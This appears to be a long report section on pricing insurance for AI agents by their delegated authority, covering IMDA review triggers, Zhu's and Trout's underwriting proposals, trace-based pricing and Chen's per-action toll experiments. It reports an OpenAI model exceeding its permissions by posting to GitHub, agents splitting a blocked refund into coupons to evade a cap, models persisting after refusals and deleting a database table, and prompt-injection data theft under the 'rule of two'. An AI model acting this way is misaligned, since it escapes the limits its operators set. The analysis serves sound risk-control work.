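IMDA lists four kinds of trigger for a review: technical changes such as a new model or tool, changes in the business, poor performance and new regulation. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. A lighter review of prompt changes is sensible only if software enforces the agent's limits, because an edit can remove a limit that exists only in the prompt, such as a ban on discussing health.

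Armesto and Kolb show that if a company only makes the tests stricter, the envelope cannot grow, because every action that passes the new tests would also have passed the old ones. This does not hold if the company adds a tool or a role. It is therefore better to sort changes by whether they might expand the agent's authority. The retailer can apply stricter limits quickly and keep the slower process for changes that might expand it.

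| Change | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| It lowers the refund limit to $150 | The technical owner makes the change and records it |
| It edits the prompt | The technical owner checks that no limit depends on the old wording |
| It moves to a new model | Staff repeat all the tests and sample more decisions for a month |
| It lets the agent issue vouchers | The business owner adds vouchers to the matrix with their own limits, and compliance approves them |

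A new model may make the agent give in to customers more easily or bypass a weak control, even though the agent's permissions stay the same.

Permissions can also change without anyone deciding to change the agent's authority. A developer might raise the payment system's limit to $500 during a busy week and forget to lower it. Zeltser suggests tracking mismatches between the recorded permissions and the ones that software enforces. The retailer could run a weekly script that compares the two and alerts the technical owner when the matrix allows $200 but the payment system would accept $500.

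## Authority in two proposals for pricing agent insurance

An insurer with a complete record of an agent's authority still has to turn that record into a price. It can treat authority as part of the exposure, so that a company whose agents have more authority buys more units of cover, or as a rating factor that raises the price of each unit. Two proposals from June and July 2026 handle this differently. Insurers have too few claims involving AI agents to show which approach is right, so both proposals rely on reasoning and on comparisons with other kinds of insurance.

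### Information risk and action risk

In *Insurance of Agentic AI* (2026), Quanyan Zhu, an engineer at New York University, separates information risk from action risk. Information risk comes from what a system tells people, such as a bad recommendation. Action risk comes from decisions that the system carries out itself and that can directly cause an insured loss. For Zhu, a system carries action risk if it can make lasting changes outside itself, a test he takes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The retailer's drafting aid carries mostly information risk, and its refund agent carries action risk.

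He then sorts systems into five classes. Some of the examples in the table come from the cases above, not from his paper.

| Class | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive system | Produces text or code but cannot act beyond the conversation | A coding assistant |
| Tool-enabled copilot | Looks things up and prepares actions for a person to approve | An assistant that prepares refunds for one-click approval |
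| Autonomous digital agent | Makes transactions, changes files or contacts outsiders | The retailer's service agent |
| Multi-agent system | Divides a task among several agents | Anthropic's shop with its AI manager |
| Cyber-physical agent | Acts on the physical world | A robot or a building's heating control |

Zhu presents the classes as steps of increasing autonomy and authority, but the top two describe how a system is built and where it works. A heating agent that may only set a thermostat between 18 and 22 degrees would be in the highest class, two steps above a purchasing agent that can spend $50,000 per order. An insurer that priced by class alone would charge more to cover the heating agent than the purchasing agent.

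A chatbot's promises are also hard to classify. Zhu does not consider chatbots that only provide information the main target of agent insurance, though he notes that they can still lead to claims over privacy, published content or professional advice. Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot said, even though the chatbot changed no records and moved no money. To account for such losses, an insurer would have to treat any message to a customer as a possible action, which would move most customer-service chatbots into a higher class.

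### Pricing by permission

Zhu is mainly concerned with what authority a company has delegated to its AI system, not whether it uses AI. He calls autonomy a "first-order rating variable" because it affects both the frequency and the severity of claims. He also names six permissions that should influence the price. The table shows how we matched them with the three kinds of authority.

| Permission | Kind of authority | Does the retailer's agent have it? |
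|---|---|---|
| Start financial transactions | Commitment | Yes, for refunds |
| Communicate with outside parties | Unreviewed publication, or commitment if the message contains a promise | Yes, in replies to reviews |
| Change live systems | Autonomous decision | Yes, in the customer database |
| Approve or deny consequential decisions | Autonomous decision | Yes, for refunds and closures |
| Handle regulated or sensitive data | None directly | Yes, order records |
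| Control physical processes | Autonomous decision | No |

The fifth row shows a gap in the three questions about authority. An agent that can read customers' pharmacy orders but cannot pay, decide or publish anything would seem to have no exposure, but if a developer later lets it send emails, it could reveal those orders to strangers. An organisation should therefore also record what data an agent can read.

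A list of permissions does not show how large each one is. The retailer's agent and the $50,000 purchasing agent would both get a "yes" in the first row. The rows also overlap, because a single refund uses both the first permission and the fourth. An insurer that charged separately for each permission would charge for the same refund twice.

Zhu wants insurers to collect five layers of evidence, and the permissions are only part of it. The last column of this table applies the layers to the retailer.

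| Layer | What the insurer collects | For the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure inventory | Use, sector, volume of transactions, autonomy, permissions | 28,200 actions a year, none of which needs approval |
| Control effectiveness | Approval steps, narrow access, logs, ways to undo actions | A $200 limit per order, but no daily limit |
| Event library | Realistic ways in which a loss could happen | Fraudsters share a story that the agent believes |
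| Severity | The cost of similar claims in other kinds of insurance | Past defamation and fraud claims |
| Dependencies | Suppliers that many customers share | The company that provides the model |

An insurer could account for an agent's authority in the price through the scenarios in the event library. Suppose the insurer estimates a 1-in-20 chance each year of a refund fraud that runs for three days before staff notice. With a daily limit of $10,000, the fraud can cost at most $30,000, which adds no more than $1,500 to the expected yearly loss. Without a daily limit, fraudsters who make 500 false claims a day at $200 each would take $300,000, which adds $15,000.

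Those figures are invented, because Zhu's paper contains no premiums and no weights for the six permissions. An insurer could agree with the whole list and still not know whether the power to make payments should add 5% to a premium or multiply it by five. Zhu acknowledges that no mature set of data on agent losses exists, and considers "disciplined uncertainty management" a more realistic aim for now than statistical precision. His claim that autonomy increases losses is plausible, but he has no data to show by how much.

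### Permissions as conditions of cover

Zhu also drafts sample policy clauses that would make authority a condition of cover. One limits cover to the AI systems and functions listed in the policy, and to their approved tools and permissions. Another requires documented human confirmation, or an equivalent control, for important transactions, outside communications and consequential decisions, unless the policy lists an exception. A third requires the company to tell the insurer about material changes, such as more autonomy, a removed approval step or a much higher volume of transactions.

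The retailer would need exceptions for all three of its agent's tasks. If it later let the agent issue vouchers without telling the insurer, it might not be covered for voucher fraud. The notice clause also limits moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for the losses. Without it, the retailer could buy cover with a refund limit of $200 and raise the limit to $2,000 the next day. Zhu warns insurers against demanding notice of every routine update or refusing claims over trivial departures from the rules.

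These clauses mainly describe granted authority, since even a manager who approves everything produces documented human confirmation. A harder problem arises when an agent exceeds its permissions, as OpenAI's model did when it posted its results on GitHub. A company would want insurance for that kind of failure, but the insurer could argue that it never agreed to cover actions outside the list. Zhu's sample definition of an AI failure would help the company because it includes unintended actions by a listed system. To avoid a dispute, the policy should state whether the list of permissions restricts that definition.

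### What underwriters would ask

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* has more than 30 authors, including people at insurers, universities and AI companies. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains AIUC-1, a standard for certifying agents. The report discloses this connection and recommends that insurers reward customers for adopting any robust standard, which could bring the company business.

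The report's questions for underwriters cover whether an agent recommends or executes actions, whether it deals with customers, whether it works with other agents, and how open-ended its job is. An underwriter would also ask who manages AI risk at the company, what that person knows and what power they have. Questions about controls cover access rights, limits on how often the agent can act, logs, test results and how the agent hands cases to people. Ideally, the report would have companies supply override rates too.

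None of the questions directly covers the largest sum that the agent may pay or promise, though an underwriter might find it among the access rights. If not, a customer-facing parcel tracker could look riskier than an internal purchasing agent that can spend $50,000 at a time.

The report also suggests checking whether the people in charge can explain the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have permission to do at most two of these things:

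- process input from sources the company does not trust
- read data that is not public
- communicate externally or make important internal changes

An attacker who hides instructions in a message usually can't steal anything unless the agent can read the message, find private data and send it out. The retailer's agent breaks the rule against combining all three abilities, since it reads strangers' messages, looks up their orders, pays refunds and posts replies. The separate review agent suggested earlier would comply because it cannot see order records.

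Refunds are harder to fix because each one involves a customer's message, an order record and a payment. The retailer could have one agent reduce each message to an order number and a reason from a fixed list, and pass only those to the agent that pays. A customer could still lie about a missing parcel but could no longer give instructions to the paying agent.

The rule counts permissions but doesn't measure how much each one allows, so the power to pay $20 counts the same as the power to pay $20,000. It also does little about ordinary mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, may well have complied with it, because the chatbot needed only public information to answer questions about fares.

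### A rating schedule for agents

Property insurers in the United States use the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which scores each community from 0 to 105.5 points on its emergency communications, fire department and water supply. Buildings in communities with better scores get lower premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar score for agents, based on how current the safeguards are, how good the monitoring is, how the agent performs under stress tests, and how well the company governs it.

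All four describe how well a company controls its agent, not how much the agent could lose. Fire insurers can use a score like this because they also know what each building is worth. A $200,000 house and a $20 million warehouse in the same town can share its score, but their owners pay very different premiums. An insurer would need a similar figure for each agent, and the agent's authority could provide one. The retailer might state, for example, that its agent can pay out at most $10,000 a day.

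### The premium formula

The report's pricing formula is:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The formula uses "exposure" and the explanation below it uses "usage" for the same term. The report gives no numbers, so the values in this table are invented for the retailer's agent.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of a loss | $4,000 |
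| Probability | Chance that an action causes a loss | 1 in 10,000 |
| Exposure | Amount of activity | 28,200 actions a year |
| System | Multiplier for the agent's features and safeguards | 1.5 |
| Sector | Multiplier for the industry | 1.0 |
| Accumulation | Multiplier for failures that hit many customers at once | 1.2 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium that the insurer keeps as profit | 20% |

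The calculation goes as follows:

1. 28,200 actions at one loss per 10,000 give 2.82 expected losses a year.
2. At $4,000 each, these cost $11,280.
3. Multiplying by 1.5, 1.0 and 1.2 gives $20,304.
4. Dividing by 0.8 gives a premium of $25,380.

Dividing by 0.8 makes the profit 20% of the premium, or $5,076. The formula has no term for the insurer's expenses, such as handling claims, so that 20% would have to cover those too.

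A single refund cannot exceed $200, so a $4,000 loss would have to come from something like a fraud involving 20 refunds or a claim over a defamatory reply. The retailer would normally bear the loss from an isolated wrong refund of $60 itself.

If the retailer sets tighter limits and the insurer lowers the system multiplier from 1.5 to 1.1, the annual premium falls by $6,768, or 27%, to $18,612. The report cites cyber insurance discounts of up to 25% for customers with excellent security, and premium differences of up to about 40% between nuclear plants after safety inspections. A 27% reduction is within the range insurers have offered elsewhere, but nobody has shown that tighter limits on an agent justify a reduction of that size.

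### Estimating the terms

Because claims data is lacking, the report would estimate probability from performance evaluations, which run the agent through ordinary tasks and count its failures. It would estimate severity partly from red teaming, in which testers attack the agent to see how much damage it can do, and partly from the cost of similar incidents that did not involve AI.

Evaluations have the advantage of testing the current agent with its current safeguards, but serious losses may be too rare to measure this way. To show with 95% confidence that the agent causes no more than one loss per 10,000 actions, the retailer would need about 30,000 realistic simulated actions without a loss, which is more actions than the agent takes in a year.

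Insurers could also count the same improvement twice. Suppose the retailer tightens its limits and new tests show one loss per 20,000 actions instead of one per 10,000. This alone halves the premium to $12,690. If the insurer also lowers the system multiplier to 1.1, the premium drops to $9,306, although the retailer made only one change. The system multiplier should cover only features that the tests did not capture.

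The accumulation term is there because customers share suppliers. According to the report, three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a faulty update could make thousands of agents overpay on the same weekend. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, prove that insuring more customers does not remove this risk. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

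q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

Here q is the chance of a shared failure, μ₁ is the average claim if it happens and μ₀ is the average claim if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a failure that raises the retailer's expected claim from $11,280 to $100,000, and that every insured company is in the same position. The standard deviation of the average claim then stays near $8,800 per customer, whether the insurer has a thousand customers or a million. The insurer therefore needs extra capital, reinsurance or an exclusion for shared failures.

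### Different actions, different losses

The 28,200 actions are a mix of refunds, account closures and public replies, which have little in common, so the formula would be more accurate if the insurer applied it to each kind separately. This table keeps the same total loss but uses different invented rates.

| Action | Number a year | Frequency | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
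| Refunds | 24,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $2,500 | $3,000 |
| Closures | 600 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,300 | $780 |
| Replies | 3,600 | 1 in 3,600 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Total | 28,200 | | | $11,280 |

In this example, replies are 13% of the actions but cause two thirds of the expected loss. Doubling the refunds would raise the expected loss by 27%, but it would raise the price by 85% if the insurer charged a single rate for all actions. Doubling the replies would raise the expected loss by 66% and the price by only 13%. An insurer that counts actions but ignores the authority behind them would therefore encourage the retailer to cut back on refunds, even though cutting back on replies would reduce the expected loss more.

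### Usage or authority as the exposure

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that revenue and headcount are crude measures of AI exposure, because one company may run a single bot that summarises documents while another of the same size has agents serving all its customers. It proposes that insurers get usage data directly from model providers, much as some car insurers use a device that records driving. Possible measures include the number of requests to a model and of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

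Usage figures from a provider are easy to obtain and hard for the customer to manipulate. But token counts are a poor guide to authority. If the retailer switched to a model that writes twice as much while considering each refund, its usage would double even if the agent refunded the same amount. Counting consequential actions would be better. The report lists the frequency of financial transactions and changes to outside systems among the data that providers could share, but does not use that frequency as the exposure term in its formula.

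Usage could work as an exposure base, but insurers may have to update their rates often, because the number of incidents per unit of usage seems to be falling. In an analysis by Trout's company, AI incidents grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by roughly 80% over the whole period. The report warns that the data are noisy and cover a short period. If the trend is real, an insurer that kept its 2023 rate per unit would have expected about five times as many incidents in 2025 as occurred. The report also finds signs that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive, which would offset some of the decline.

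Zhu includes permissions in the exposure inventory, along with transaction volume. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* measures exposure by usage and treats autonomy as a system feature that adjusts the price. The choice between these approaches makes a large difference for a busy agent with little authority or a rarely used agent with a lot of it.

Suppose the parcel tracker sends a million messages a year and the purchasing agent places 200 orders of up to $50,000. The rates from the retailer's example give an expected loss of 40 cents per action. The last row of the table uses separate rates for each agent instead.

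| | Parcel tracker | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a year | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Expected loss at 40 cents per action | $400,000 | $80 |
| Separate rates | 1 loss per 100,000 actions, $50 each | 1 loss per 200 actions, $20,000 each |
| Expected loss at separate rates | $500 | $20,000 |

A shared rate would make the tracker far too expensive to insure and the purchasing agent almost free. No ordinary system multiplier could correct this, because the multiplier would have to be 250 for the purchasing agent and about a thousandth for the tracker. The formula works for both agents only if the insurer estimates severity and probability separately for each. Authority then affects the price mostly through severity, because an agent that can spend $50,000 can make expensive mistakes.

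If an insurer based premiums on permissions alone, the purchasing agent's premium would reflect its $50,000 limit even in a month without orders, and the tracker's would be low however many messages it sent. The tracker's premium would be too low, since a million messages offer more chances for error than a thousand. Zhu wants insurers to consider both permissions and volume but does not explain how to combine them.

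One way to price the insurance is to separate mistakes from attacks. Mistakes become more common as an agent does more work. A fraudster trying to trick a company's purchasing agent into one large order cares mainly about what the agent can buy, and may not mind whether it places 200 orders a year or 100. Suppose the agent's expected loss is $12,000 from mistakes and $8,000 from attacks. If the company halves its orders, the expected loss from mistakes falls to $6,000 while the expected loss from attacks stays the same, for a total of $14,000. A price based only on usage would fall to $10,000, which is too low.

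The number of refunds passes Bouska's test of proportionality as an exposure base for mistakes, but the refund limit does not. If the retailer doubles the limit from $200 to $400, losses from mistakes will probably rise by much less, because the average refund is only $60. The limit therefore works better as a rating factor for mistakes. Losses from attacks may be close to proportional to the limit, because a fraudster will usually take as much as he can. An insurer could reasonably use the number of actions as the base for mistakes and the largest possible payout as the base for attacks. *Insuring Every Action* would go further and price each action separately.

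### Pricing from a log of actions

Xu and colleagues propose a method called trace-economic underwriting. A trace is a log of the tools an agent used and the messages it sent during a task. The method treats each task as a separate unit of insurance, made up of the customer, the type of task and the trace.

Software first scores each action:

r = α × (weighted sum of blast radius, uncertainty, timing and attribution)

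α measures how hard an action is to reverse. Reading a file scores 0, sending an external message 0.8, making a final payment 0.9 and deleting something permanently 1. Blast radius is how much the action could affect, and attribution is how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent from the log. Because α multiplies everything else, an action that only reads data adds nothing to the calculated risk.

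The software then combines the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions and converts the result into a probability of failure. Finally, it calculates a loss from the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. The premium consists of the expected loss, a loading, and an extra charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

In one example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a live database without a trial run. The database change accounts for nearly all the risk, and the final probability of failure is 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324. This calculation uses the score of the riskiest action, but the paper's stated rule is to average the scores of the riskiest fifth, which would lower the probability to about 13%.

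The researchers tested the method on simulated tasks and on real logs from SWE-smith, a collection of programming tasks performed by AI agents.

| Test | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of prices | 25,000 simulated tasks | Average error of $569, against $17,700 with one flat price |
| Prediction of failure | 5,000 real programming logs | Ranked a failed task above a successful one 64% of the time |
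| Choosing when to intervene | 1,000 real programming logs | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%, with intervention in 18.8% of tasks |
| Plausibility of labels | 300 real programming logs | A second expert accepted 295 suggested labels unchanged |

The first result is much weaker than it looks. The simulation draws a hidden probability of failure for each task, then generates the log from it with some random noise. The correct price is this probability multiplied by the average cost of a failure. The simulated logs therefore contain most of the information needed to calculate the correct price, and real logs might contain far less.

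The 64% on real logs is only a modest improvement on random guessing, which would rank the failed task higher half the time. Failure here means the agent did not complete a programming task, which may cost nobody any money. The intervention test used real actions, but the researchers assigned dollar values to them using their own rules. The 72% reduction is in calculated losses, since no insurer had paid any claims.

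The expert check likewise can show that the labels seem reasonable, but not that the dollar amounts are right. The reviewers fully endorsed the reason given for a loss in 53.7% of the logs and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues recognise these limits and do not present their figures as final insurance rates.

### Whether authority predicts loss

The experiments do not show that authority predicts loss, because the researchers never change an agent's permissions while holding everything else constant. Each agent has what they call a defined role, with a fixed kind of task and limited permissions. Their simulated customers range from read-only users with average assets of $2,000 to financial departments with $250,000. These groups differ in assets and tasks as well as authority, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of authority.

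Irreversibility is the method's closest measure to authority, but it describes what an agent did, not what it was allowed to do. An agent with permission to delete a database scores zero on irreversibility if it only reads files. Removing irreversibility damaged the ranking of simulated tasks more than removing any other measure, and the correlation with the true risk fell from 0.948 to 0.751. However, this result comes from a simulation in which the researchers decided how strongly irreversibility would follow the hidden risk.

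The paper makes a better case for limiting authority before trying to price it. Its main theorem is about how many past tasks an insurer needs before prices based on logs reliably beat a flat price. Other things being equal, that number grows roughly in proportion to the number of features needed to describe the agent's behaviour. If describing a refund agent takes ten features and describing a general-purpose assistant takes a thousand, the insurer needs about a hundred times as many past tasks for the assistant. Narrow permissions could therefore make an agent easier to insure even if they did not reduce its losses.

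Accurate prices alone would not keep an insurer solvent. In the simulations, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of cases when the charge for extreme losses was moderate. A much higher charge raised this share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

An insurer could test the effect of authority directly by randomly assigning tighter or looser limits to similar retailers that use the same agent. The retailer in the formula example expects 2.82 losses a year. Suppose tighter limits reduce losses by 27%, as the change in its system multiplier implies. With ten retailers in each group, the insurer would expect about 28 losses in a year under the looser limits and 21 under the tighter ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a hundred in each group, it would expect about 282 and 207, which would be fairly convincing evidence that tighter limits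 reduce losses.

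## Pricing each action: the Authority Frontier experiments

An insurer could charge for each of an agent's actions just before the agent takes it, instead of pricing the agent's authority once a year. Hao-Hsuan Chen, a researcher in risk management and insurance at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, proposed this in May 2026 in *Insuring Every Action*. Under the proposal, software called the Actuarial Action Interface sits between the agent and every tool that can change something outside the agent. The interface estimates what an action might cost and allows it only if a reserve for losses can cover the estimate.

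*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) supplies the mathematics for pricing actions. Only actions with outside effects, such as payments, emails and database changes, carry a price. The agent can reason and write text for free until it tries to act on the result.

### Seven classes of action

The interface assigns each action to one of seven classes based on its effect, not the tool's name. The class depends on whether the action moves money, reaches a third party, or changes stored data, and whether someone can reverse the change. Each class has a safer substitute that the agent can fall back on.

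| Class | Customer-service example | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | View an order | None needed |
| Additive write | Save an internal note, draft an email | None needed |
| Modifying write | Update an address | Show the change without making it |
| Destructive | Delete an account permanently | Record the proposed deletion |
| Low monetary | Issue a coupon within a cap | Draft the payment for approval |
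| High monetary | Pay a refund above the cap | Draft the payment for approval |
| External commitment | Email a customer | Save the email as a draft |

When an action meets several tests, Chen's examples suggest that money takes priority, then third parties, then stored data. A refund both moves money and reaches a customer, and Chen treats it as monetary. An email to a customer may also add a record to the company's files, but Chen treats it as an external commitment. The labels are not always consistent, since booking a flight is a high monetary action in one list and an external commitment in another.

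The substitute should keep the agent's intention while committing the company to as little as possible. Chen requires the contract to fix the substitute in advance, because the price depends on how the action compares with it. A company that could choose afterwards would pick a risky substitute to make the action look cheap.

### How the toll works

Chen's name for the price of an action is its toll. It measures how much risk the action adds compared with the substitute:

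toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it uses the substitute)

The symbol ρ stands for a risk measure, which is a rule for turning an uncertain loss into a single sum of money. The simplest one is the average loss. Chen mainly uses a measure that gives extra weight to large losses:

ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γL))

Here L is the loss, and a larger γ means more caution. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that a customer has no right to a $200 refund, and having staff approve a draft costs $2 of their time. The average loss from paying is $20. With γ at 0.01, the measure gives about $49, and subtracting the $2 for staff approval leaves a toll of about $47. If an action is less risky than its substitute, the toll is zero, and the company gets no credit.

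Chen proves that an action has a positive toll whenever it could cause a loss that no later step can repair, provided the risk measure is sensitive to that loss. But giving an agent such an action does not always raise the capital an insurer needs, because in this model the capital depends on the riskiest action the agent is allowed to take. If the purchasing agent that can spend $50,000 per order could also pay $200 refunds, each refund would have a toll, but the capital requirement might stay the same.

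### Quote, bind and commit

The interface handles every action in three stages. For a $200 refund, they work like this:

1. The agent proposes the refund. It has no credentials for the payment system, so it cannot pay by itself.
2. **Quote.** The interface converts the proposal into a standard form, checks conditions such as whether the order exists, and looks up the substitute. It then calculates the reserve, which is the estimated toll plus a safety margin. Nothing outside has changed yet.
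3. **Bind.** If the remaining budget covers the reserve, the interface sets that amount aside and issues a token, a digital permit for this one refund. Otherwise it uses the substitute or asks a person.
4. **Commit.** The software that carries out the refund checks the token and pays. If the order, the contract or the budget record has changed since the quote, the token no longer works, and the interface must quote again or use the substitute.

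If a proposal is ambiguous, the interface prices up to five plausible readings and uses the highest price. This keeps an agent from lowering its reserve by being vague.

The reserve budget is the total amount available for these reserves. It shrinks with every action, and Chen does not put money back when an action turns out well. The interface might therefore approve a $200 refund in the morning and refuse an identical one in the afternoon. An authorisation matrix would approve both refunds or refuse both, unless they crossed a total limit.

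In return, the company gets a guarantee about its total losses. Suppose the agent takes 50 actions, and each has at most a 0.1% chance of costing more than its reserve. The chance that total losses ever exceed total reserves is then at most 5%. But this holds only if the estimates are sound. Chen acknowledges that standard statistical methods for setting the margin assume that future actions resemble past ones, whereas an agent may change its behaviour in response to the prices.

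### The Authority Frontier

With a larger reserve budget, the interface lets more actions through. Chen's Authority Frontier is a curve that shows what share of the agent's proposed authority the interface releases at each budget:

share released = (total weight of actions carried out) ÷ (total weight of actions proposed)

Chen averages this share over many tasks. Each action's weight depends on its class and, for payments and external commitments, also on its size. Suppose an agent proposes a coupon with weight 1, an address change with weight 2, an email with weight 3 and a refund with weight 4. The share is 3 out of 10, or 30%, if the budget covers only the first two, and 60% if it also covers the email.

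The cap that separates low from high payments stays fixed as the budget changes. If the cap were a tenth of the budget instead, a $200 refund would be a high monetary action and need a reserve at a budget of $1,000, but at $2,000 it would become a low one and might need none. Part of the rise in the curve would then come from relabelling the refund, and nobody could tell how much authority the extra reserve had added.

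Chen's refund simulator shows such a curve most clearly. It has five scripted cases: an ordinary return, a suspicious refund, a goodwill coupon, a change of address and a request to delete an account. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a loss, since otherwise the interface could get a perfect score by blocking everything.

| Reserve budget | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
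| 100 or less | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

Chen also tried an ordinary fixed cap on each action, which released 75% of the authority with an average loss of $287. A reserve budget of 700 released slightly more authority with about half the loss. This is the best result for the proposal, although it comes from five cases whose losses Chen chose.

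### Results in four environments

Chen drew the same curve for three other environments. Two use published logs from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The third uses a database on which three language models had to do maintenance work. Chen summarises each curve by its Capital@50, the smallest reserve budget that releases half of the authority.

| Environment | Data | Capital@50 | Average reserve to release everything |
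|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5 scripted cases | 289 | 520 |
| Shop | 30 published logs | 576 | 400 |
| Airline | 30 published logs | 1,014 | 1,032 |
| Database | 360 recorded runs | 6,457 | 9,602 |

The database needs about 22 times as much reserve as the refunds. Chen argues that the ranking depends on how hard it is to undo the worst action in each environment. Refunds have a cap, a shop can usually correct an order, an airline booking involves other companies, and a deleted database table is gone unless there is a backup.

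That explanation is plausible, but the 22 also reflects the dollar values Chen assigned to each loss. Dividing each Capital@50 by the average reserve needed to release everything removes most of the difference in scale. The results are 0.56 for refunds, 0.67 for the database, 0.98 for the airline and 1.44 for the shop. The largest is only 2.6 times the smallest, and the database drops from the most demanding environment to the second least demanding.

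The figures also look more exact than they are. Chen tested the refund simulator at budgets of 200 and 400 but not in between, so 289 appears to be an interpolation. The description of the database results states that no tested budget released half of the authority, but it also gives a maximum of 55%, which is consistent with the 6,457 in the table.

A single summary figure can hide sudden jumps in loss. In the database environment, a budget of 6,250 allowed no table deletions, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, a 4% increase, the agent deleted a table in 53% of runs and the average loss quadrupled to $947. The Capital@50 of 6,457 lies between those two budgets, so a company that released half of the authority would be close to letting its agent delete tables. In the airline logs, the estimated loss rises fourteenfold between budgets of 500 and 750, as the budget becomes large enough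 to allow reservations.

### Replayed logs and the live test

None of these four curves shows how an agent reacts to a refusal. For the database, Chen recorded what the models proposed when unrestricted, then ran the same proposals through the interface at different budgets, which makes the budgets easy to compare. The τ-bench logs came from an older model, GPT-4o, and Chen replayed them without the simulated customers. The refund cases followed a script.

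In a separate live test, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini each worked on a real test database through the interface. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still important, and the other was to clean up rows that someone had marked as outdated. Chen ran every combination of model, task and budget five times.

With a budget of 500, the interface prevented the whole loss ($1,350 for the table and $700 for the rows) in all 30 runs. Deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,359, so the interface could never have allowed it on that budget. The result confirms that the software enforces its own rule, but it cannot show that 6,359 is the right price. One of the 30 runs also had a failure in the connection to the model.

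The models differed more in what they did after a refusal. Chen measured the average number of further priced actions each model proposed after the first refusal.

| Model | Further proposals, table task | Further proposals, rows task | Table deletions with a budget of 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.0 | 2.4 | 5 of 5 runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2 of 5 runs |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0 | 1.2 | 5 of 5 runs |

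GPT-5.4 mini was the most persistent model on the first task and the least persistent on the second. With only five runs in each case, some of this could be chance. Persistence still matters, because the company may have left open a route that bypasses the interface.

The last column bears directly on whether authority predicts loss. Chen varied an agent's permissions while keeping everything else the same, which Xu and colleagues never did. No model lost anything with the smaller budget, but with the larger one, both GPT models lost $1,350 per run on the table task. DeepSeek lost an average of $540 because in three runs it never proposed the deletion. More authority therefore led to more loss, though the amount varied by model. Because Chen designed the task so that using the extra authority was a mistake, the test cannot show how often agents misuse authority in ordinary work.

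### The retailer's agent under the seven classes

With a $100 cap between low and high payments, the actions of the retailer's service agent fall into these classes.

| Action | Class | If the budget cannot cover the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| $60 refund | Low monetary | This refund needs no reserve while the running total is within the cap |
| $200 refund | High monetary | The agent drafts it for staff to approve |
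| Account closure | Destructive | The agent records the proposed closure |
| Reply on an outside site | External commitment | The agent saves a draft |
| Reply on the retailer's own site | Additive write or external commitment | The agent posts it anyway, or saves a draft |

The closure counts as destructive, just as it counted as a delete in Zeltser's matrix. An action's class depends on its real effect, so the retailer could not get a lower reserve by renaming the closure tool "archive account". Chen tested this kind of renaming, and the interface still treated the permanent deletion as destructive.

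A reply on the retailer's own site could count as either an additive write or an external commitment. Technically, the agent may only be adding a row to the retailer's database, which is one of Chen's examples of an additive write. Additive writes never need a reserve, so with the first label the retailer would in effect have approved these replies in advance. A reply on an outside site is clearly an external commitment because it goes into another company's system.

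Yet shoppers can read both replies. Chen includes third-party communications among the effects that a contract may price, and a public reply is surely one, wherever it appears. The definition exempts changes that the agent can undo freely and at once. The agent may be able to delete a reply from the retailer's site, but it cannot undo the effect on shoppers who have already read it. Both replies are therefore better read as external commitments, and the contract should state this.

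The choice matters because 240 of the agent's 300 monthly replies appear on the retailer's own site. If they counted as additive writes, the agent could post all 240 without a reserve, including any that accused a customer of fraud. Even the stricter class treats an accusation and an apology alike unless the interface estimates a different loss for each. Chen's examples of external commitments are emails, reports and bookings, not public posts. Reading order records also requires no reserve. Chen counts what an agent reads separately but leaves pricing privacy breaches to later work.

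### Splitting one large action into small ones

An agent can get around a cap by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. In one of Chen's tests, the interface blocked a $500 refund because it needed a reserve of 675 and the budget was 500. Ten $50 coupons, each within the cap, needed no reserve, and the full $500 went out.

Chen answers this by pricing the running total. If E is the exposure so far, e is the new action's exposure and Φ is the total charge for a given exposure, then:

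toll for the new action = Φ(E + e) − Φ(E)

For refunds and coupons, Chen sets Φ at 1.5 times the amount by which the running total exceeds $50. Five payments of $100 then carry tolls of 75, 150, 150, 150 and 150, which add up to 675, the same as the toll on one payment of $500. The sum is the same however the money is divided, because each toll is the increase in Φ since the last payment, so the intermediate values cancel out.

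The equal price does not fully solve the problem. On a budget of 500, the agent could still issue seven $50 coupons with a combined reserve of 450 before the interface blocked the eighth. Chen therefore has the interface price the whole set before it allows the first coupon. This helps only if the interface can identify the coupons as a set, and a fraudster who requests ten coupons, one a day, would not disclose that they are connected.

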